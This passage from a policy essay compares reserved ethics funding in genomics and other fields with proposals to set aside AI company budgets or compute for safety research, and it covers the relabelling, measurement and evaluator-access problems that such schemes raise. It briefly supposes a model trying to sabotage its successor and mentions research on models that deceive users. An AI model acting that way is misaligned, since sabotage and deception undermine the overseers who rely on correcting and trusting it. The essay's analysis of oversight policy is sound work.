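Accounts differ on whether Congress required the 3 percent, but most of the evidence suggests that it didn't. Gore was one senator expressing a wish, and as Dolan and colleagues quote it, the 1993 act that fixed NIH's share covers only the NIH genome centre. The department's own descriptions don't mention a legal duty either. Human Genome News' *DOE ELSI Program Emphasizes Education, Privacy* (1993) attributes the spending to the difficult questions that genetic information would raise. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Projects in Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* (1999) says only that the two agencies "have committed" 3 to 5 percent of their budgets. An instruction in one of the department's annual spending laws, or in a committee report attached to one, would be evidence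 of a requirement, but none of these accounts cites one. The share was probably a voluntary commitment made under political pressure.

The programme spent its first $1.4 million in fiscal 1991. By 1999 it was spending $2.6 million a year, about a quarter of what NIH spent. NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), the final report of LeRoy Walters's planning group, gives the total by then as $18.2 million, but the yearly figures in its appendix add up to $18.5 million.

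Much of the money went to education. The department paid for museum exhibits, public television series, Spanish-language radio programmes and a teaching unit sent to high school biology teachers across the country. It also paid for nine conferences that taught genetics to about 884 judges. Its other main subject was privacy, and it supported George Annas's model Genetic Privacy Act, which the planning group thought had directly influenced state bills. The group found the effects of the education projects harder to assess. One of its eight members, Joseph McInerney, had himself produced school materials with the department's money.

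Teachers could use such materials to start a debate about genetic privacy, but a museum exhibit is not a means of investigating its funders. The department therefore spent a good part of its 3 percent on explaining the genome project to the public, which did little to examine the project.

The Department of Energy also gave its own staff more say over the awards than NIH, where officials outside the ethics programme assembled the review panels. One programme manager at the department, who also ran two other programmes, usually sent each application to three experts and then chose the winners with a senior official. Scholars could apply at any time of year and adapt the format to their project, which suited lawyers and philosophers better than NIH's long standard form. But the process depended heavily on one person's judgement and free time.

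Some of the Department of Energy's ELSI money stayed inside the department. Its Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a grant in 1999 to model the economic effects of gene patents. Michael Yesley, who complained that the ELSI programme suppressed certain subjects, worked on the department's share of the programme from Los Alamos, another of its laboratories. He later concluded that an advisory committee would have done a much better job.

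The end of the programme is poorly documented. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Program*, a notice probably from 2001, still invited applications on four topics, including genetics in the workplace and the storage of tissue samples. In 2004 the department helped NIH start the first university centres for ELSI research. A department web page archived in January 2009 still listed a contact for scholars seeking grants, though it may have been out of date. Dolan and colleagues say the department "ultimately retired" the programme but give no year.

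### The Netherlands, Norway and Canada

In 2001 the Dutch government allocated €189 million to genomics and earmarked 4 percent of it, about €7.6 million, for ethical, legal, social, economic and psychological questions. It also set up an independent body, the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, to run the research. In 2004 the initiative raised the share to 5 percent and divided it between projects that scholars proposed themselves and a new Centre for Society and Genomics.

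The centre was large for its field. *Adapt or perish* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) reports that it had €25 million for research, communication and education, and ran about 50 research projects with the initiative's 15 other centres. Nearly all its projects involved some collaboration or contact with genomics researchers. The centre's funding was about to expire when the article appeared.

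The Research Council of Norway first funded ELSA, the European name for the field (the A stands for "aspects"), through a separate programme. Its first round, from 2002 to 2007, focused on genomics, and its second, from 2008 to 2014, on nanotechnology and new materials. The work then continued inside the council's technology programmes, such as BIOTEK2021 and NANO2021, which spent between 2 and 5 percent of their funds on it. A range is weaker than a fixed share, since a programme with 100 million kroner could cut its ethics spending from 5 million to 2 million and stay within the range. As their names suggest, both programmes were planned to run until 2021, although Dolan and colleagues still described them as ongoing in 2022.

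Canada included ethics in its contribution to the Human Genome Project from 1992 to 1997. Genome Canada, a non-profit corporation partly funded by the federal government, has funded such research since 2000 and added economic and environmental questions to the usual ethical, legal and social ones. Dolan and colleagues report no fixed share for this research. Genome Canada has instead required its large scientific projects to include it, so the amount depends on what each project proposes. Scientists who want these grants have to find an ethicist or social scientist to work with, which guarantees some work for researchers in those fields but lets the scientists choose who gets it.

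### Responsible research and innovation

The European Union introduced the ELSA label in 1994, replacing the "implications" in ELSI with "aspects". Zwart and colleagues explain that "implications" made it sound as if the science came first and its effects on society followed directly. The new word also helped European scholars distance themselves from the complaint that American ELSI researchers were too supportive of genomics.

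The EU replaced ELSA with "responsible research and innovation" in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Under this approach, researchers, companies and the public should respond to each other throughout a project, so that its products are acceptable, sustainable and worth having. René von Schomberg, a European Commission official and leading advocate of the term, said that ELSA had treated ethics as a set of restrictions, whereas under the new approach people ask what good a technology should do.

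Zwart and colleagues call this a caricature of ELSA, whose researchers had often worked with scientists at the design stage. They had a stake in the older approach, but they are right that the new programmes gave more weight to industry, jobs and competitiveness. The Dutch version paid for joint projects with private companies, and a recent call for proposals listed the eligible issues and the questions applicants had to address on each. A philosopher who doubts that farmers need a new genetically modified crop would have trouble finding a company to work with.

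The regulation that created Horizon 2020 reserved €462 million, 0.6 percent of the budget, for a part of the programme called Science with and for Society. This part was the main source of money for responsible research and innovation. Only some of the money paid for ethics, because it also covered public engagement, open access to publications, gender equality and science education.

The successor programme, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), has no separate part of this kind and instead encourages responsible research throughout. Panels still check the ethics of individual proposals, for instance whether researchers will obtain proper consent, but they have no money or mandate to study where a whole field is heading.

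### Nanotechnology and neuroethics

Congress knew of the genome precedent when it legislated on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 requires the federal programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, fund research on them and include such work in its large research centres, but it does not set a percentage of the budget for this work.

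At a House hearing that spring on the social effects of nanotechnology, Langdon Winner complained that bioethicists rarely say "no". He warned Congress against simply paying for a new profession of nanotechnology ethicists and recommended panels of ordinary citizens. The act mentions citizens' panels as one way to get public input. From 2005, the National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society, in Arizona and California. Its funding for both ended about a decade later, but the legal duty to consider ethics remained.

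The BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to develop tools for studying the brain, began in 2013. NIH appointed a group of outside experts to advise its part of the initiative on ethics and later offered grants for neuroethics, the study of moral questions about brain research. In 2016 Congress gave the initiative ten years of additional money and reserved none of it for ethics. Neuroethics funding therefore depended on NIH officials, as ELSI funding had before 1993.

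### Closeness and distance

Most of the European and Canadian schemes encouraged ethicists to work beside scientists. The best argument for this rests on a problem that Zwart and colleagues take from the British writer David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and people have come to depend on it. An ethicist in the laboratory may hear about a design choice while the scientists can still change it, which is probably no longer possible once the article is published.

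An ethicist also has to understand the science she is discussing. Zwart and colleagues argue that scholars who show drafts to the scientists they study make fewer mistakes and more precise criticisms. They admit that the scientific programmes often decided in advance which problems the ethicists would address, as NIH had in its haemochromatosis study. They propose continued dialogue as a remedy, which should correct factual errors but is less useful to an ethicist whose next grant depends on the scientists.

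A group of British-funded researchers published a manifesto calling for a "post-ELSI" approach, in which social scientists would help design the research instead of assessing its consequences from outside. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow had tried something similar at an American centre for synthetic biology, which invited him to join as an active participant.

Myskja and colleagues object that ELSI researchers had experimented with collaboration from the start, so there was nothing to replace. They also worry that funders who adopt the new label will support only collaborative work and exclude researchers who use other methods. This seems the more serious danger, because a historian who thinks a whole field rests on a mistake can't easily do her work as a member of its design team.

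The Dutch initiative used its 5 percent to fund both the centre, which worked beside the genomics researchers, and a separate competition for scholars who preferred to work alone. A funder can support both arrangements, but this only helps if it protects both, because scientists will usually find the scholars who work with them more useful.

### Did a legal basis keep the money flowing?

The table compares the schemes, with NIH's for reference.

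| Scheme | Share | Legal basis | Who awarded the money | Work inside science projects | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | At least 5% | Act of 1993, no end date | Institute director, after peer review | A small part | Running in 2026 |
| Department of Energy | 3% | Apparently the department's own decision | Officials, after outside review | Little | Ended, year unclear |
| Netherlands | 4%, later 5% | Government budget, then the Genomics Initiative's | Genomics Initiative and the national research council | Much of it | Centre's funding expiring in 2014 |
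| Norway | 2–5% | Programme budgets | Research council | Some | Unclear after 2021 |
| Genome Canada | No fixed share reported | Funding agreements with government | Genome Canada | Most of it | Running in 2022 |
| European Union | 0.6%, for more than ethics | Regulation for 2014–2020 | European Commission | Some | Ended as a separate programme |
| US nanotechnology | None | Act of 2003, no amount | National Science Foundation and other agencies | Some | Two main centres closed |
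| BRAIN Initiative | None | None | NIH | Some | Active in 2022 |

Five of these schemes had a fixed share or range. NIH's is the only one known to be running in 2026 and the only one that rests on a law with no end date. This is weak evidence that the law protected the money, because if the law made no difference and one of the five survived by luck, there would still be a one-in-five chance that it was NIH's.

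A rival explanation is that NIH's genome institute is permanent, so there has always been a budget from which to take 5 percent. The Human Genome Project and the Dutch initiative were temporary, and once they ended there was no budget to take a share from. Genome Canada also fits this explanation, because it has outlasted the Human Genome Project and was still funding ethics research in 2022 without a statutory share.

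The Department of Energy is the hardest case for the rival explanation. After 2003 it still had a budget for studying the genomes of microbes and plants. A statute that reserved 3 percent of its entire genome research budget might have kept the ethics programme alive, whereas a promise about the human genome could lapse when that work was done. But an agency can keep such a promise without a statute, as NIH did from 1990 to 1993, even after Watson resigned.

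The schemes' legal bases differ widely in how long they last and whether they set an amount. The EU's share was set in a regulation that covered only seven years. The American nanotechnology act has no end date, but it names no amount, so an agency can comply by holding a small workshop. NIH's act specifies a figure and has no expiry date.

The expiry date probably matters because it determines which side has to do the persuading. When the Dutch centre's money ran out, its supporters had to convince a funder to start paying again, at a time when industrial partnerships were popular. Anyone who wants to abolish NIH's 5 percent has to get Congress to change the law, and few members of Congress have any reason to spend time on it.

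## Proposals to reserve part of AI budgets for safety

James Watson promised money for ethics nearly five years before Congress wrote that promise into law. In July 2023 OpenAI made a similar promise to its safety researchers, and within a year people familiar with their work said the company had not kept it. Scientists, a sociologist and a group of forecasters have since proposed other ways to reserve money or computing power for AI safety. Only the sociologist modelled her proposal on the genome project, but all the proposals face problems that the project's ethics programme had already faced.

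### What people have proposed

OpenAI promised compute, which is time on the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the four years.

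OpenAI's promise covered only 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, though the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, told its newsletter's readers that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. AI companies add chips quickly, so a fixed amount of compute soon becomes a smaller share of the total. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to safety. If it uses 50 units in the first year and doubles its use every year, it will have used 750 units after four years, and the 20 units for safety will be less than 3 percent of that.

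The following May, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given it this compute. By then both leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI could have argued that it might still keep the promise, since three of the four years remained and it had always expected other teams to contribute. Outsiders could not settle the matter without the company's internal records.

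In October 2023, 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the work behind modern AI, asked for a much larger share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also described the one-third share as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable, but the comparison is loose because two-thirds of the budget would remain for everything else.

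Most of the research they wanted was technical, such as finding out how AI systems work inside, making them behave reliably in unfamiliar situations and testing them for dangerous abilities. They also listed reducing bias and defending society against people who misuse AI. Besides money, they wanted regulators to give outside auditors deep access to AI systems, and governments to be ready to halt development if necessary.

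The sociologist Alondra Nelson (2025) drew directly on the genome precedent in *An ELSI for AI*, published in *Science* that September. She began with harms that people had already suffered. The parents of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and a man had reportedly spent more than two days in jail because facial recognition software misidentified him. According to Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, she proposed four principles: integrating ethics research, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. That summary gives no percentage for the funding, and without one the principle would be about as easy to satisfy as the nanotechnology act of 2003.

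The most detailed scheme is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of forecasters wrote in about a week in the summer of 2026 and called tentative. Under this scheme, once AI can fully automate programming, the government would require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for building more capable systems. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The forecasters suggested starting the safety requirement at around 5 percent and urged the government and companies to pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent immediately.

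They probably would not have asked for a pilot if a federal minimum had already been in force. The government did not introduce one that September either, when six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

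The table compares the proposals that name a figure with the ethics programme at NIH.

| Scheme | Amount | Share of what | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, since 1993 | At least 5% | Genome institute's extramural budget | Outside scholars, after peer review |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 | The company |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | At least one third | AI research budgets | Companies and public funders |
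| AI Futures Project, 2026 | About 5%, later 25% | All of a company's compute | The company or outside nonprofits |

### A share of what, and who counts it

As at the genome institute, the amount reserved depends heavily on which spending the percentage applies to. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. According to the same reports, it spent $4.1 billion on training models. Five percent of total expenses would be $485 million, and 5 percent of training spending would be $205 million.

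The budget used to calculate the safety share can also shrink without anyone breaking the rule. According to estimates that Gan cites, research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a law had reserved a tenth of research compute for safety, safety's share of total compute spending would have fallen from about 7.5 to 5 percent. A company could also lower that share by reclassifying some of its research as customer service.

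Compute is in some ways easier to measure than money, but reserving it favours compute-heavy research. Some safety experiments need thousands of chips, while philosophers and lawyers who study what happens to people after a false facial recognition match need almost none. NIH's standard grant form had favoured surveys over legal and philosophical work, and a minimum share of compute would probably push AI safety research towards large experiments in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues proposed a share of the budget and doubted that extra computing power alone would solve the problems they listed.

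Enforcing a reserved share also requires measuring it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of one week in July, in which about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for research led by its own AI, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Gan notes that the 6 percent figure relied on staff's best-effort labels, and that the company says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic would need better records before an auditor could enforce a minimum.

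It is also unclear what the 6 percent covers. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the compute went towards "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research. Anthropic runs more than 30,000 AI agents on research and engineering at any one time, and checking what they do takes compute. If this checking counts towards a minimum safety share, the company's share can rise just because it uses more agents. The checking may be essential, but it is an ordinary expense of running the agents.

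Even with perfect records, people would disagree about which research is safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and commercial benefits, and thinks a regulator, who knows less than the company, would struggle to separate them. It therefore wants auditors to check whether the company has published the work, which is simpler. A company that used its safety compute to build better products would then pay for all the research and share the results with its competitors.

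But if companies had to publish their safety experiments, they would keep their best systems out of them, since publication could reveal how those systems work. The safety research might then be about systems that nobody uses any more. The forecasters would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and would let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. They would start the reserved share at 5 percent because they could accept the loss even if companies wasted all of it.

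Gan's model suggests how much the classification matters. In it, a regulator must fix the division of compute among customers, safety research and capability research (work on making AI more powerful) before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the main comparison, not knowing this raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, as long as safety research did not also make AI more capable. When it did, there was room for more safety work than the rule required, and the increase could reach 5.9 points. The model's risks are assumed, not measured, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But the result suggests that regulators can set a minimum without knowing which safety research will succeed, provided they can tell how much of it also speeds up AI development.

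### The relabelling problem

Suppose a new law requires a laboratory with a research budget of 1,000 to spend one third of it, or 333, on safety. The laboratory already spends 250 on three teams: one stops the chatbot from insulting customers, another tests whether new versions break old features, and a third protects the company's code from thieves. All of this work has something to do with safety, so the managers relabel it as safety research, and the laboratory needs to spend only 83 more to comply.

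If the law instead required 5 percent for new outside studies, the laboratory could not relabel existing work, so the law would add the full 50. The one-third rule requires almost seven times as much but adds only two-thirds more. If the managers had found 290 to relabel, the one-third rule would have added only 43, less than the 5 percent rule.

A regulator could try to prevent this by counting only what a company spends above the previous year's level. But a company that expected the law would then have a reason to classify as little spending as possible as "safety" in the year before it took effect. A company that had always spent heavily on safety would also have to find as much new money as one that had ignored it.

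The 250 of existing work may be useful, and the new 83 might do more good than the outside 50, because company researchers can experiment on systems that outsiders never see. But because of relabelling, the public can learn very little from the headline percentage about what the law has changed.

The NIH ethics programme mostly avoided this problem by paying outside scholars for new proposals, which made it hard for the genome institute to count spending on sequencing machines as ethics research. The Department of Energy had more room to relabel other spending as ethics work, as its museum exhibits showed.

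### How far the genome comparison holds

As with the genome project, the enterprise under scrutiny would provide the money. A safety researcher at an AI company depends on her employer even more than an ELSI grantee depended on NIH, because the company can stop her from publishing or dismiss her.

Research funded from a reserved safety budget could also leave out the question of whether to go ahead at all, as happened before. Bengio and colleagues listed many research problems for the reserved third, but not whether anyone should build such powerful systems. The omission is reasonable, because few people would trust an AI company's study of whether the company should exist.

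Yet employees of AI companies have raised a version of this question without a reserved budget. In the summer of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. Their jobs did not stop them from speaking, but it's harder to know how many others stayed quiet.

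The comparison is weaker for the work itself. ELSI scholars studied what doctors, insurers and employers would do with genetic information, whereas AI safety researchers also try to fix the product, for example by finding out why a model deceives its users and how to train it to stop. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of this research, because customers don't want an unreliable product. They have far less reason to pay for a study that might show they should withdraw the product. Nelson's proposal is closest to the original ELSI programme, because it starts with harm to the public and with research that a company would be unlikely to commission.

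Problems are also easier to fix when ethics or safety staff work closely with those doing the technical work. The programme's clearest effect on the genome project was the new procedure for recruiting DNA donors, which came from ethics staff who worked alongside the scientists. An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system can publish it, but only the company can retrain the system. A rule that sent all the reserved money outside the companies would therefore do more to help critics find flaws than to help engineers fix them.

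Congress could reserve 5 percent of the genome budget because it supplied the money. Private AI companies get their research money from investors and customers, so the government would need a regulation, a tax or a condition in its contracts to reserve part of it. Congress could easily reserve part of its own AI research grants for safety, but this would not affect the companies that build the most powerful systems.

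Those companies also spend on a much larger scale. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to share registration figures reported by Gan. Five percent of that is $278 million, and the NIH programme took 24 years to award slightly more. Outside scholars could not spend such sums well at first, because there are too few of them and training takes years. A law could make an exception for years with too few good proposals, as the 1993 act does.

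Money is also less useful to researchers who lack access to what they study. The genome project published its sequence, and a scholar who wanted to study insurance discrimination didn't need a laboratory's permission. Someone who wants to know how an AI company trains its models, or how those models behave before release, has to ask the company. Making Science Public lists private control among the main differences between AI and genomics. It adds that the most important decisions, such as what a system should optimise for, are expressed in mathematics that most people cannot follow.

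A recent example shows how much depends on the company's goodwill. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company, which has called for a slower pace, was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic decided what the public could see, and it redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He thought the missing details could help others speed up, which may well be true.

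If AI development really has doubled in speed within a year, the slowness of grant programmes is also a problem. The cystic fibrosis studies took six years from the call for applications to the expert panel. In that time, a company would usually have replaced the AI system being studied several times.

Reserved money has never given anyone the power to stop the research. The ELSI Working Group, for example, could not halt any experiments. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a review board with more power. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set it up in 1976 to decide how Harvard and MIT could carry out recombinant DNA experiments, and the universities faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules.

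The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Scientists had to explain their plans to people outside the field, and residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city council passed its own rules in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The threat of a ban probably made the scientists more patient in those meetings than they would have been with an ethics grantee. But the city could ban experiments only within Cambridge, and an AI company can move its work much more easily than Harvard can.

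A large enough reserved share can slow the work, even though its recipients can't order anyone to stop. The genome project could give up 5 percent of its budget with little effect on its work. The AI Futures Project's scheme is meant to slow companies down, and its two minimums together would leave them only a twentieth of their compute for building more capable systems.

### Shares, taxes and outside evaluators

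The best argument for a reserved share is that its supporters do not have to win the funding again every year. NIH's ethics budget has survived several changes of director and administration, while OpenAI's safety team lasted less than a year. A reserved share also applies equally to every company. The AI Futures Project thinks a government would struggle to use a compute minimum against a company it disliked. It also thinks outsiders could detect corruption more easily, because a company either used the compute for the stated purpose or did not.

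Early safety spending may be especially valuable because knowledge gained now can protect every later system. In Gan's scenario, unrestricted AI development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A company that raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and keeps it there reduces the risk to about 58 percent. A company that starts with more than a third and later lowers its share reduces the risk to 51 percent, at the same cost to customers. These figures depend entirely on the assumptions, but the reasoning favours starting high, whereas NIH started at 3 percent and rose to 5.

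If a company takes compute for safety from its customers, they get less service now. If it takes the compute from capability research, they wait longer for better models. Gan calculates that taking it from research does less harm once research uses more than about 64 percent of the company's compute. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes compute for free users, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

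A tax would avoid most of the accounting. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use, should pay for safety research. Officials can count chips much more easily than they can decide whether an experiment was about safety, and a company can't relabel money it has already paid to the government. But Congress would have to pass the tax, and a later Congress could spend the revenue on something else. Researchers funded by the tax would also still need a company's permission to examine its systems.

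It would be harder to divert money from an endowed fund. If AI companies made a single payment of $1 billion to an independent foundation that spent 5 percent a year, it would have $50 million to spend annually, about twice the NIH programme's budget in 2023. Its trustees could pay for studies of whether to build a certain kind of AI at all, and no company could reduce the foundation's income afterwards. The size of the first gift matters a great deal, as the Kennedy Institute discovered. The companies would also have to stay out of choosing the trustees.

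Outside evaluators look first at a company's conduct and pay little attention to how much it spends. The AI Futures Project thinks that, ideally, several independent groups would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then use whatever method reduced the risk most. If it caught a model trying to sabotage its successor, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model at once, whereas a company that only had to meet a 25 percent minimum for safety spending could leave the model running and still comply.

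The forecasters admit several weaknesses. Companies would press the evaluators to call their systems safe. A hostile government could misuse the evaluators' judgements, which are much harder to check than a percentage. The system would also give companies little reason to pay for research that might take ten years to produce anything, the kind of work a reserved share protects best.

Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. This would solve much of the access problem at that one company, but only for as long as it chooses to continue the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues would require such access by law.

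Legal access and a small share for outsiders would probably work better together than alone. The imaginary laboratory would pay its 50 into a fund outside its control, and the fund's researchers would have a right to examine its systems. The laboratory's own safety work would not count towards the 50, so its managers would gain nothing by relabelling work as safety, and they would still have commercial reasons to do much of the safety work. The fund's researchers could ask whether the laboratory should release its next system. If they concluded that it should not, somebody in government would still need the authority to act.
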